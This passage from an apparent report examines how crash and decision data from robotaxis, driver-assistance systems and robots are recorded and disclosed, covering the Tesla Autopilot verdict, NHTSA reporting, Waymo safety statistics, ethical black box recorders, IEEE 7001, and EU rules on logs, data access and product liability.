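Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, filed a brief supporting the company in July. So did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who want the court to at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open in November, when Tesla again urged the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks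 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

Getting a crash record through a lawsuit is slow and expensive. It took more than five years to obtain the snapshot, and the case continued only because the plaintiffs refused a confidential settlement, which would probably have kept the data private. New European rules let a court presume that a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose evidence when ordered to.

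### The federal duty to report a crash

NHTSA's Standing General Order was meant to give the regulator crash information without a lawsuit. NHTSA issued it in June 2021, two years after the Florida crash, and Cruise filed its three reports under it. The order covers driverless systems and driver assistance such as Autopilot. A company must report any crash serious enough to qualify if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The time window matters because a system may hand control back, or a driver may grab the wheel, just before the impact.

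The threshold for reporting a crash is low for driverless cars, and at first almost any property damage met it. The threshold is higher for driver assistance, where reportable crashes include those involving a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA relaxed its reporting order in 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, and they need not report property damage below $1,000.

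NHTSA publishes the reports as a large table, but companies may claim that three of the entries are confidential business information:

- the version of the automated system;
- whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for;
- the narrative, a written description of what happened.

An outsider would most want to read these entries. Without the narrative, the table might show that a car hit a fixed object at low speed and nobody was hurt, but not whether the software misjudged a gap, another driver forced the car off course or a remote operator was steering. Outsiders also need the software version to tell whether crashes became more common after an update.

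Companies have used this option differently. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and Amazon's Zoox have let NHTSA publish their narratives. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 and claimed confidentiality for its crash narratives there during the first six months, as it had long done for Autopilot. Waymo became the largest American robotaxi operator while its narratives were public, which suggests that publication does little commercial harm, although a detailed account of a failure could conceivably help a competitor.

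Publishing narratives would not be enough, because the companies write them. The narrative in Cruise's first report left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA could detect the omission only because it also had the video. The order does not routinely require companies to hand over video or logs, so the regulator must know enough to ask for them.

California required companies testing driverless cars to report each collision in writing. Cruise decided that this rule did not apply to the October 2 crash because the robotaxi was operating under a commercial deployment permit. Under that interpretation, a company had to give the public less information about a car once testing ended.

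### Judging a closed system by its results

All this matters less if the cars rarely hurt anyone. Carl Hansen of Coco made this argument about the company's delivery robots, and Waymo can make it with far better data.

In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published the most detailed comparison with human drivers, in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports filed under the Standing General Order, over 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, up to January 2025. They compared these with crashes by human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for vehicle and road type. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury, 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. Waymo did not do significantly worse than people in any of the eleven crash types the researchers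 examined.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles than for human drivers. This is a useful check because a successful claim depends on who was at fault, whereas the crash comparison counts every collision, even when somebody drives into a stationary Waymo. By September 2025 Waymo had covered 127 million driverless miles and was reporting about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

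Waymo has an interest in these results and supplies the mileage. But outsiders can check the crashes against NHTSA's table, and the differences in crash rates are too large for any likely error in the mileage to explain. Human drivers also fail to report many minor crashes, while Waymo has to report nearly all of its own, so a comparison that ignores this would make Waymo look worse than it is.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London makes the general case for relying on results. Some people argue that doctors should not use a diagnostic system that cannot explain its conclusions. London replies that medicine has never met this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. Doctors use these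 drugs because trials show that they work. Theories about how a treatment works have also led doctors to adopt treatments that later failed in trials. London argues that when the underlying science is uncertain, careful tests of accuracy protect patients better than an explanation does.

The Cruise crash gives this argument some unexpected support. The rule of moving a damaged car out of traffic had a clear and sensible explanation, and a regulator who read it beforehand might well have approved it, but it made the woman's injuries worse.

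Still, London's argument defends systems that nobody can fully explain, not systems that only the maker may inspect. It also requires rigorous testing on the specific task. Drug regulators examine trial data and collect reports of side effects, and a manufacturer cannot change a pill overnight after approval. Waymo's results are persuasive largely because a federal order made it disclose its crashes. If the order lapsed, or every company withheld its crash narratives, outsiders would find it much harder to judge robotaxis by their results.

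### What crash rates leave out

Even a record of no deaths over Waymo's 127 million miles would be only weak evidence that a fleet prevents deaths. At RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, average American drivers would be expected to cause or suffer about 1.4 deaths over that distance, and by chance alone they would have none about a quarter of the time (e^−1.4 ≈ 0.25). Serious injuries are more common, but the estimated 85% reduction rests on two Waymo crashes, compared with about 13 expected at the human rate. The true reduction could plausibly be as low as 39%.

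The Cruise case shows how a good safety record can hide a rare failure. The October 2 crash was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Vogt called it an extremely rare event and cited the company's overall safety record as a reason to keep the fleet running. But one such injury in five million miles is compatible with a true rate as high as one per 1.1 million. More importantly, every car in the fleet had the same rule for pulling over after a collision. The log of a single crash was enough to show how dangerous that rule was, but the mileage could not show it until a car hit somebody in a way that made pulling over harmful.

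An update can also make past results less informative. Waymo's 127 million miles combine many versions of its software, and even the safest version's record is weak evidence of how safe the next one will be. Human drivers have about 0.23 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so by the rule of three, a new version would need to drive about 13 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than they are. At two million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in 2025, this takes six or seven weeks, and by then the company may have changed the software again.

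Crash rates miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In late 2025 the school district in Austin reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past school buses that were stopped to let children on or off. The district knew because its buses carry cameras. Waymo updated the software, but the district recorded more violations afterwards, and in December the company recalled the software in about 3,000 cars. No child had been hurt, so the violations would not have appeared in the injury figures.

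A fleet's average crash rate cannot explain an individual crash. Tesla publishes figures that it says show that cars using Autopilot crash less often than others. Even if these figures are right, the jury in Miami could not have learned from them whether this car detected Benavides Leon, whether it warned McGee, or whether it should have allowed Autopilot on that road; those answers were in the snapshot. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access to its cars' crash data, and that he could not recover the same file from a car that crashed today.

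## The ethical black box and IEEE 7001: recording what a robot sensed and decided

Greentheonly could read the Tesla snapshot because he had long experience with the company's cars. Very few people have such experience with a delivery robot or a humanoid, and a maker can change its file format at any time. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, want every robot to carry a recorder with a public format. They call it an ethical black box because they consider it irresponsible to put robots among people without one.

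### The argument from aviation

Large aircraft began carrying flight data recorders in 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka argue that robots need an equivalent that continuously records sensor readings and the robot's internal state. They consider this record critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and therefore who is responsible. They also doubt that the public will trust robots without it.

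In *Robust and transparent governance is key to building trust in driverless cars* (Robohub, 2016), Winfield had already imagined an investigation without such a recorder. A driverless car kills a girl on a bicycle and alerts its maker within seconds. The maker investigates its own car, announces weeks later that it has updated the software, and refuses to share the technical details because they are its intellectual property. In a second version, an independent agency reads the car's log with its own tools, because the whole industry uses one format. The agency explains the fault within days, and the repair needs its approval. The Key Largo crash three years later was more like the first version.

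Robot makers have little reason to agree on a common log format on their own. A private format helps them find faults just as well as a public one, which would also give evidence to people who may want to sue them. Winfield therefore proposes, in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, that the law should require a standard recorder in all robots and some other AI systems.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) points to a weakness in the comparison with aviation, though it does not quite draw the conclusion. Air accident investigators collect information to improve safety, and other people may not use it to punish staff or pursue legal claims, which encourages witnesses to speak openly. But Winfield and Jirotka also want their recorder to establish responsibility, and a maker that expects its logs to appear in court has a reason to log as little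 as possible. Keeping the logs out of court would be hard to justify to someone like Dillon Angulo, who needed the crash data to get compensation. It would probably be better to require a minimum set of data, so that a maker cannot protect itself by recording less.

### What the draft standard records

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of such a standard for robots that interact with people. The recorder can be a module in the robot's own software or a separate program connected to it. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot.

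One record identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person, with contact details. Another gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. All the rest describe the robot's operation, using these fields:

| Field | Contents | Possible use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamps | The recorder's clock and the robot's clock | Putting events in order; finding out whether the clocks disagreed |
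| Sensor values | Touch, infrared, tilt, acceleration, temperature and others | Checking whether an obstacle or a knock registered |
| Actuator demand and actual value | What the software told each motor to do, and the position the motor reached | Separating a bad command from a motor that did not follow a good one |
| Sound and pictures | Short recordings and still images | Comparing the robot's readings with the scene |
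| Text command and reply | The instruction as the robot understood it, and its answer | Finding out whether the robot misheard |
| Decision code and reason | A four-digit code for the next action, with an optional explanation | Finding out what the robot chose, and on what stated grounds |
| Battery and Wi-Fi | Charge level, connection and signal strength | Detecting a loss of power or contact |

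The draft includes a sample record from a small wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. The sixth and seventh sensors read 0.23 and 0.15, and the others all read 0.05. The decision code is 0020, with the reason "obstacle detected", and the robot is turning left to avoid something on its right. An investigator can compare the reason with the sensor values and see that two sensors did give unusual readings.

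A maker could comply with the draft and still record almost nothing, because every field in the table except the time stamps is optional. The maker or operator also decides what the decision codes mean, so an investigator who finds code 0020 without an explanation would have to ask the company, even though the recorder is supposed to make that unnecessary.

The suggested recording rates suit slow robots. The default is one record of motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and one picture every ten seconds, or fewer if the robot moves slowly. The recorder logs a user's commands as they occur. In the Cruise crash, the woman entered the robotaxi's lane and the car commanded braking in the last second before impact. A recorder that logged data every two seconds could have missed both events.

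When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest ones. The recorder therefore needs little memory, but somebody has to secure it soon after an accident, because a care robot that keeps moving around the flat may gradually erase the evidence.

### The cost of keeping pictures

Numbers take up little room. A recorder that stores 50 signals ten times a second, at 8 bytes a reading, needs

50 × 10 × 8 × 3,600 = 14,400,000 bytes, or 14.4 megabytes an hour.

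One video stream at 2 megabits a second needs

2,000,000 ÷ 8 × 3,600 = 900,000,000 bytes, or 900 megabytes an hour.

A 64-gigabyte memory card would hold about six months of the signals but only three days of the video, so makers will be tempted to leave the video out.

Without pictures, though, the log records only how the robot's software interpreted the world. While Cruise's robotaxi was dragging the woman, a log of detected objects would have shown no pedestrian, although a side camera had her legs in view. An investigator could not have told from that log whether the camera had failed to capture her or the software had failed to recognise her in the image, and these faults need different repairs.

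The draft standard's still pictures are a compromise between storage and coverage. Its example picture is 307,200 bytes, so recording one every ten seconds would take about 111 megabytes an hour, or twice that in the draft's format, which stores pictures as text. A delivery robot moving at 1.4 metres a second would travel 14 metres between pictures. Continuous video would probably be more useful, with the recorder overwriting it after a few minutes unless an impact or an emergency stop occurs. This would still lose near misses that the robot didn't detect.

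### The staged accidents

Winfield and Jirotka's research project, RoboTIPS, has tested the recorder by staging accidents. Volunteers play the victim and the witnesses, mostly without knowing the whole story beforehand. Investigators, who know only what type of robot is involved, then inspect the scene, interview the witnesses and read the log.

In the first scenario, from the 2020 paper, an elderly woman called Rose falls while reaching for a high cupboard, and her care robot does not call for help. In the invented investigation, the log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the flat's central hub and that its sensors were giving faulty data. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem. Only the interviews reveal that a cleaner wiped the robot with disinfectant every week, which had almost certainly damaged the sensors,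 and that Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet.

The investigators test each suspected cause by asking whether the outcome would have been the same without it. They find that the connection mattered most, because even if the robot had heard Rose or detected her fall, it could not have raised the alarm without the hub. The bracelet also depended on the hub. Their first recommendation is a backup connection through the mobile network. The case illustrates the method well, but it is not evidence that the method works, because the same people invented the clues and the solution.

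The project then staged a version of the accident with Pepper, a commercial humanoid. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) reports that investigators in the April 2022 rehearsal correctly worked out the robot's role from the log and from witnesses who were "not always reliable". It leaves out their detailed findings so that the project could use the scenario again. RoboTIPS reports that different investigators also succeeded in July 2022. In June 2023, a third team found out why a girl's robot dog had begun to misbehave, in a scenario that included a software virus. The project staged only the investigation that time, to spare a child the distress in the story.

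*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, by Winfield, Webb and colleagues, describes the most informative exercise, held in February 2024. In the scenario, a warehouse worker called Paul wore a powered frame that helped him lift. A recorder stored twelve values a second from the muscle sensors, the commands to the motors, and the position, torque and temperature of the elbows. Paul got into a scuffle with a colleague, Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Paul then carried on working alone, against a manager's advice, until a box fell on his face.

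The log largely settled the cause of the second accident. Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped responding, while the manager suspected that Paul was too upset to control it. All the recorded values had dropped to zero at the time of the fall, so the investigators inferred that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the organisers had disconnected the power themselves. But the log could not show that the manager had told Paul to rest or that company rules required a supervisor to be present, which the investigators learned from the interviews.

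The investigators never found out whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not pushed him. But an unplanned fault had stopped the recorder from storing the muscle readings, and the investigators could not be confident without them.

In the exercise, a row of zeros could mean that the exoskeleton had lost power or that the recorder had failed, so the team now recommends a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is switched on and working. The investigators found the data hard to interpret without an expert on exoskeletons. They also wished they had read the log before the interviews, because they would have asked better questions.

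None of these exercises had a second team investigate the same accident without the log, so they cannot show how much difference the log made. The people who ran the exercises also designed the recorder, so their reports of its faults are more convincing than their general praise.

### IEEE 7001 and its levels

An accident log is of little use to someone who wants to know what a robot in front of them is about to do. Winfield also worked on a broader standard for this reason, and set out its starting point in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017). Different people need different information about the same care robot:

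- its user should be able to understand what it might do and ask why it has just done something;
- a safety certifier needs technical details and verified test results;
- an accident investigator needs logs from before and during the accident;
- a lawyer or expert witness needs enough information to give evidence;
- the wider public needs an accessible explanation of how such robots work.

The engineering association IEEE published the finished standard as IEEE 7001-2021. It keeps roughly these five groups and gives each its own scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5. The levels describe features that an assessor can check. For an ordinary user they are, in outline:

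| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that explains the general principles and gives examples of expected behaviour |
| 2 | Interactive training |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the robot has just done |
| 4 | A brief explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the circumstances |

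Rose's robot would score 1 if it came with a suitable manual, and 2 if Rose could also practise with it. It would not reach 3, because nothing in the story suggests that Rose could ask it to explain itself. Its spoken requests for help don't count, because they reported a fault rather than explaining an action. The robot would do better on the investigators' scale, because it kept a log. It would do badly on the scale for bystanders, such as the paramedic who saw it moving around and could only describe its movement as aimless. Averaging these scores would be misleading, because a good log doesn't help a bystander understand what the robot is doing.

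Level 3 also creates a small conflict with the ethical black box. The robot could answer "Why did you just do that?" by looking up its own log, but the draft standard lets data flow only into the recorder. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction. Keeping a second copy of the log for the robot to read would avoid the conflict.

A buyer or regulator has to choose which IEEE 7001 level a particular robot must reach, because the standard does not set one. The higher levels are worth paying for only if explanations help people.

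### Does watching a robot's decisions help?

Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson tested this with a small wheeled robot that moved around looking for people. *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017) describes a display that showed the robot's plan as a diagram and highlighted the parts as they became active. In one experiment, people watched a video of the robot online, some with the display beside it. In another, visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot, with or without the live display. The researchers then asked what the robot was doing and why, and scored the accuracy of the answers out of six.

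People who saw only the robot scored about 1.9 on average in both experiments. Those who also saw the display scored about 3.4 with the video and 3.5 at the science centre. The display nearly doubled the average score, but people who saw it still got little more than half marks.

Only a few dozen people took part in each experiment, but the similar results in two settings make a fluke unlikely. The result is harder to extend to other robots. The researchers had written this robot's plan by hand, so the display could show the real steps that produced its behaviour, but a robot that runs on a learned policy has no such plan to display. The questions also tested whether people understood what they had just seen, which is easier than predicting what the robot would do elsewhere.

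### TRACE: measuring whether a log is complete

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes TRACE, a system meant to make a robot's decisions auditable even when it uses neural networks to recognise objects. TRACE stores which sensor readings support each detected object, what the robot inferred from them, which actions it considered and why it chose one. It also stores the conditions under which the robot would have acted differently. In one example, a simulated warehouse robot detects a worker 1.5 metres away and stops. The log records the distance and a collision risk of 0.70 as reasons, and records that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away.

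Temel defines three measures of auditability:

- **Evidence traceability** is the share of the factors in a decision for which the log contains a documented link back to a sensor reading.
- **Temporal continuity** is 1 minus the share of the time for which the log has gaps.
- **Decision reconstructability** is the share of decisions for which the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason for the choice. A decision with only two of these counts as zero.

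Over 500 simulated decisions, TRACE scored 98.6%, 99.0% and 98.1%. The simulated robot made ten decisions a second, so the test covers the equivalent of 50 seconds of work.

The last two scores don't fit the rest of the results. Temel states that 23 of the 500 decisions were not fully reconstructable, which gives 95.4%, not 98.1%. The results for the five scenarios do average 98.1%, but they include figures such as 96.6%, which is impossible if each of a scenario's 100 decisions counts as either complete or incomplete. For continuity, four scenarios scored 100% and one scored 99%, an average of 99.8%.

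A more basic problem is that Temel chose how often the logging would fail. The simulation cut off the stated reason in 2% of cases and failed to finish the list of alternative conditions in 2.5%. Together these rates predict 22 or 23 incomplete records in 500, almost exactly what the test found. The test therefore shows that the software behaves as its designer specified, but not how often the logging would fail on a working robot. The paper's much lower scores for other explanation methods are Temel's estimates, because Temel did not run those methods.

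The three measures are still a useful checklist and would expose the gaps that the draft black box standard allows. But they only measure whether the log contains a reason, not whether that reason is true. Also, no independent engineer tried to reconstruct a decision from the records.

Recording this much detail also takes a lot of storage. At 2 to 5 kilobytes a decision, one robot would produce 70 to 175 megabytes an hour, not counting video. Temel estimates that 100,000 robots would need more than 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes) to keep six months of records. Compression might reduce this to between 2 and 5 petabytes, though nobody has tried it at that scale.

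### The recorder that the law already requires in some cars

Cars with automated lane keeping must carry a much simpler recorder in countries that apply UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021. The regulation covers systems that drive the car within a motorway lane. The recorder logs when the system switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over, and when the driver overrides it with the steering wheel, brake or accelerator. It also logs emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and serious failures. Each entry has a date and time, and some also include a reason.

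This record mainly shows who or what was in control, which is often the key question when a car and its driver share the driving. It does not show what the car detected or which path it planned. If George McGee's car had carried only this recorder, the jury could have learned that the system was on and that McGee was pressing the accelerator, but not that the car had detected the parked SUV and a pedestrian. The record would be even less useful for a robotaxi like Cruise's, because everyone already knows that the software was driving.

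UN negotiators set June 2026 as the target for adopting a broader regulation on automated driving. The drafts kept a recorder of this kind and would also require the maker to present a structured case that its system is safe and report on how it performs in traffic. Regulators could learn more about a system's design from the safety case and reports than from the recorder, though most of the information would come from the maker.

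### Privacy, trust in the log, and adoption

An ethical black box in a home would record a great deal about people who did nothing wrong. Pepper has four microphones and two cameras, and Winfield and colleagues want its recorder to store samples from all of them. Rose might accept this for her safety, but her neighbour and her cleaner would be recorded too. Blurring their faces or dropping the sound could remove evidence an investigator needs.

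Keeping the data on the robot and overwriting it quickly reduces the risk. Such a recorder would be less intrusive than a robot that sends the same pictures to its maker's server. People also need to know who may open the recorder, and when. The draft standard does not yet cover this, since Winfield describes the draft as incomplete and limited to the data and its format. Requiring both the owner's consent and a recorded incident might work in homes, but on a pavement nobody can ask every passer-by for their consent.

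It is also reasonable to distrust a log written by the system under suspicion. The draft's checksum offers little protection, because it detects accidental damage, and anyone who alters a record on purpose can simply calculate a new checksum. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, a paper on software agents, rank protection against tampering in four levels:

- at level 0, anyone with access can change entries without leaving a trace;
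- at level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries;
- at level 2, each entry contains a code calculated from the one before, so changing one entry breaks the links after it;
- at level 3, a digital signature lets outsiders check the record without relying on the system that wrote it.

In one test, checking actions in advance and keeping tamper-evident records delayed a software agent by a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so strong protection doesn't have to be slow. But if the maker holds the signing key, it could alter the log and sign it again. To prevent this, the key would have to stay inside the recorder or with an independent party.

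A signature proves only that nobody has changed an entry since the system wrote it. One of the Newag trains displayed a compressor fault when its date lock triggered, although the compressor was working. A recorder connected to the same software would have stored and signed the false fault. Investigators can guard against this by comparing entries from different sources. For example, readings from a pressure sensor wired directly to the recorder could have contradicted the reported fault. The draft has separate fields for what a motor was told to do and what it did, so investigators can make a similar check if the maker fills in both.

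Adoption has been slow. RoboTIPS and its partners have built recorders for several research robots, Pepper and the exoskeleton. Tribonix, which makes the exoskeleton, took part in the staged accident. The project has also presented the draft to robotics experts and policymakers at a parliamentary group's meeting in Britain, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*. No large robot maker appears to have adopted the format. By contrast, the UN rules require an automated lane-keeping system to have a recorder before it can be approved.

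Organisations that buy or approve robots can apply this kind of pressure too. *Ethical Governance is essential to building Trust in Robotics and AI Systems* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) points out that governments can spread a voluntary standard by making it a condition of their contracts. A hospital that buys care robots could ask for a complete log and a minimum IEEE 7001 score for each stakeholder group. A city such as Chicago could do the same when it decides whether to extend a trial of delivery robots.

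## European Union law: logs, data access and evidence

A hospital or a city can require a recorder only through its own contracts. From January 2027, the European Union will require makers of many kinds of machinery to design it to keep certain records. Other EU laws determine who may read them.

An invented accident illustrates what these laws provide. In March 2027, a maker sells a new mobile robot to a warehouse company. The robot has a learned safety function, a neural network that searches the camera images for people and stops the robot if somebody is in the way. The maker sends a software update in June. On November 15, 2027, the robot fails to stop, hits a worker and breaks her leg. She wants to know whether the robot detected her and, if not, why.

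### The Machinery Regulation: two records for the authorities

The most important law here is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from January 20, 2027. Robots put on the market before then fall under a 2006 directive, which doesn't include the regulation's logging duties. The regulation excludes trains, cars and many household appliances, so it would not have covered Newag's trains or Cruise's robotaxis, and it probably doesn't cover robot vacuums.

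Annex III, section 1.2.1, requires two records:

- **Interventions and software versions.** The machine must log interventions and each version of the safety software that somebody uploads after the sale. The log must stay available for five years after the upload.
- **Safety decisions.** A machine with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that works with some autonomy must also record data on how its safety software reaches decisions, and keep the data for one year.

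Both records exist "exclusively" to show that the machine meets the safety requirements when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Neither the worker nor her employer can use these provisions to demand a copy.

Besides the logs, an authority can request the source code or programming logic in the maker's technical documentation if it needs them to check compliance. Article 10 requires the maker to keep that documentation for at least ten years. This power suits learned software badly, because the regulation defines source code as the currently installed version, written in a programming language that people can understand. A network's weights hardly fit that description, and after the next update the installed version will no longer be the one that hit the worker. The maker must also provide all the information necessary to demonstrate compliance, which probably closes both gaps,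 though a reluctant maker could dispute that.

It is less clear whether the robot has to record its safety decisions at all, because the regulation does not define "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies. But many makers fix the weights before sale and could argue that the network no longer evolves. That reading would be unfortunate, because a fixed network is just as hard to interpret as one that is still learning.

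The same phrase determines whether an independent body must assess the safety function before the maker can sell the robot. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm that this assessment is mandatory for machinery in Part A of Annex I. Part A includes self-evolving safety functions that use machine learning. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, industry associations complained that nobody had settled what this category covers. The rest of the example assumes that it covers the robot.

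### The AI Act: postponed, and no longer direct

Article 12 of the AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems, which include many safety functions, to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 74 gives authorities access to source code, but only if they need it to check compliance and have found tests and documents insufficient.

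None of these articles now applies directly to the warehouse robot. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, made two relevant changes:

- It postponed the high-risk rules. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. For the separate list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, it moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.
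- It moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where almost none of the act's requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

VDMA, the German machine builders' association, had lobbied for the second change, although it preferred the original rules to a complicated compromise. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards, notes that the proposal came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

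Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that the change temporarily leaves machinery makers without equivalent AI-specific rules. This is partly right, because the Machinery Regulation has no detailed requirements on training data or bias. But it does require a record of safety decisions, which makers must keep for twice the AI Act's minimum period.

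The AI Act's high-risk rules would not have applied to the robot in the example anyway. Its maker sold it in March 2027, before even the original start date of August 2027, and the act exempts systems sold before the rules apply unless their design later changes significantly. For robots sold between August 2027 and August 2028, the postponement alone would have created a gap, whichever law covered machinery.

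The effect after 2028 is harder to predict. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says the aim was to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes. The Commission must carry over the AI Act's requirements on logging, retention by the provider, quality management, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The list omits the duty to keep logs that falls on the organisation using the system, so the warehouse company might never have to keep its own copy. It also omits the AI Act's rule on source code, but this matters less because the Machinery Regulation already gives authorities access on easier terms.

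### The Data Act: a right for the employer

The Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, is more useful to someone who wants data without going through authorities or courts. Users of a connected product can request the data it generates in use from the company that holds it, usually the maker. The company must provide the data free of charge, without undue delay and in the same quality that it has itself. Products put on the market after September 12, 2026, must also give users direct access to the data where relevant and technically feasible.

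The user is whoever owns or rents the product, so the right belongs to the warehouse company, not the injured worker. The company could ask for the camera images, distance readings and motor commands from November 15, or tell the maker to send them to an independent engineer. But it may not want to if the data could show that it had ignored a warning or blocked the robot's view with badly stacked pallets.

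The right mainly covers raw readings and data with only basic processing. It does not cover information that the maker derives from the readings with complex proprietary software. A camera image should therefore qualify, but the network's classification of the worker as a pallet might not, although that is what she most needs to know. The act also sets no minimum storage period. The seller only has to tell the buyer beforehand how long it intends to keep the data.

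Makers can protect trade secrets in three ways:

1. The maker can insist on confidentiality measures before it hands over the data.
2. It can withhold the data if the user won't agree to those measures or breaks them.
3. In exceptional circumstances it can refuse even with such measures in place, if it shows that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage.

A maker that withholds data must give written reasons and notify the national authority, and the user can challenge the decision. This compromise is reasonable in principle, but the maker decides first, and a warehouse company with little interest in the data may not challenge the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed also letting makers refuse to share data when secrets might leak to countries with weaker protection.

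### The Cyber Resilience Act: components and attacks

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, most of which apply from December 11, 2027. From that date, makers must list the software components in each new product. They must keep the list with their technical documentation for at least ten years and give it to an authority on a reasoned request, but they don't have to show it to customers. The duty doesn't cover a robot sold in March 2027 unless somebody substantially modifies it after the act applies. A component list could show that a robot uses an image-processing library with a known flaw, but it would not explain how the network behaves.

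The duty to report security problems started earlier, on September 11, 2026, and covers products already on the market. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The maker must also inform affected users, so the warehouse company should find out if an attacker had disabled the robot's detection of people. But if the network fails to recognise a crouching person and nobody is exploiting a security flaw, the maker would have nothing to report under this act.

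### The Product Liability Directive: what a court can order

Makers usually know far more about their products than the people those products injure, which Chambers' *Defective by Design* identifies as a long-standing obstacle to claims. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is meant to reduce this advantage. It covers products, including software, that makers put on the market after December 8, 2026. Member states must bring their laws into line with it by December 9 of that year. If the worker's country misses that deadline, she generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

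A claim would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The worker sues the maker and presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. Medical records and a colleague who saw the robot hit her without braking might be enough.
2. At her request, the court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence that it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court must consider trade secrets, and it can keep them confidential during and after the case. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help if the log consisted of private codes.
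3. If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The maker may try to rebut this.
4. The worker still has to prove her injury and its connection to the defect. The court presumes the connection if the defect typically causes that kind of injury.

The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such an injury. According to the directive's preamble, the absence of a legally required log is such a breach. Article 10(4) may matter even more for learned systems, because nobody may be able to explain why the network failed even if the maker discloses everything it has. Under that article, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the worker only has to show that a defect, or its connection to her injury, is likely.

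A maker can still claim that the evidence does not exist, as Tesla did in the Benavides case. The Machinery Regulation makes this claim harder to defend, because the robot must record its safety decisions and keep the data for a year. A maker with no record of the accident in early 2028 would have to explain why.

After November 15, 2028, however, the maker could truthfully reply that it had deleted the record when the law allowed. The worker has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. She could therefore sue after 18 months, still in time, and find that the most important evidence had been deleted. She would be wise to ask the maker and her employer in writing to preserve the data straight after the accident, though national law determines what happens if they ignore the request. A retention period of at least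 three years would fit the liability rules better.

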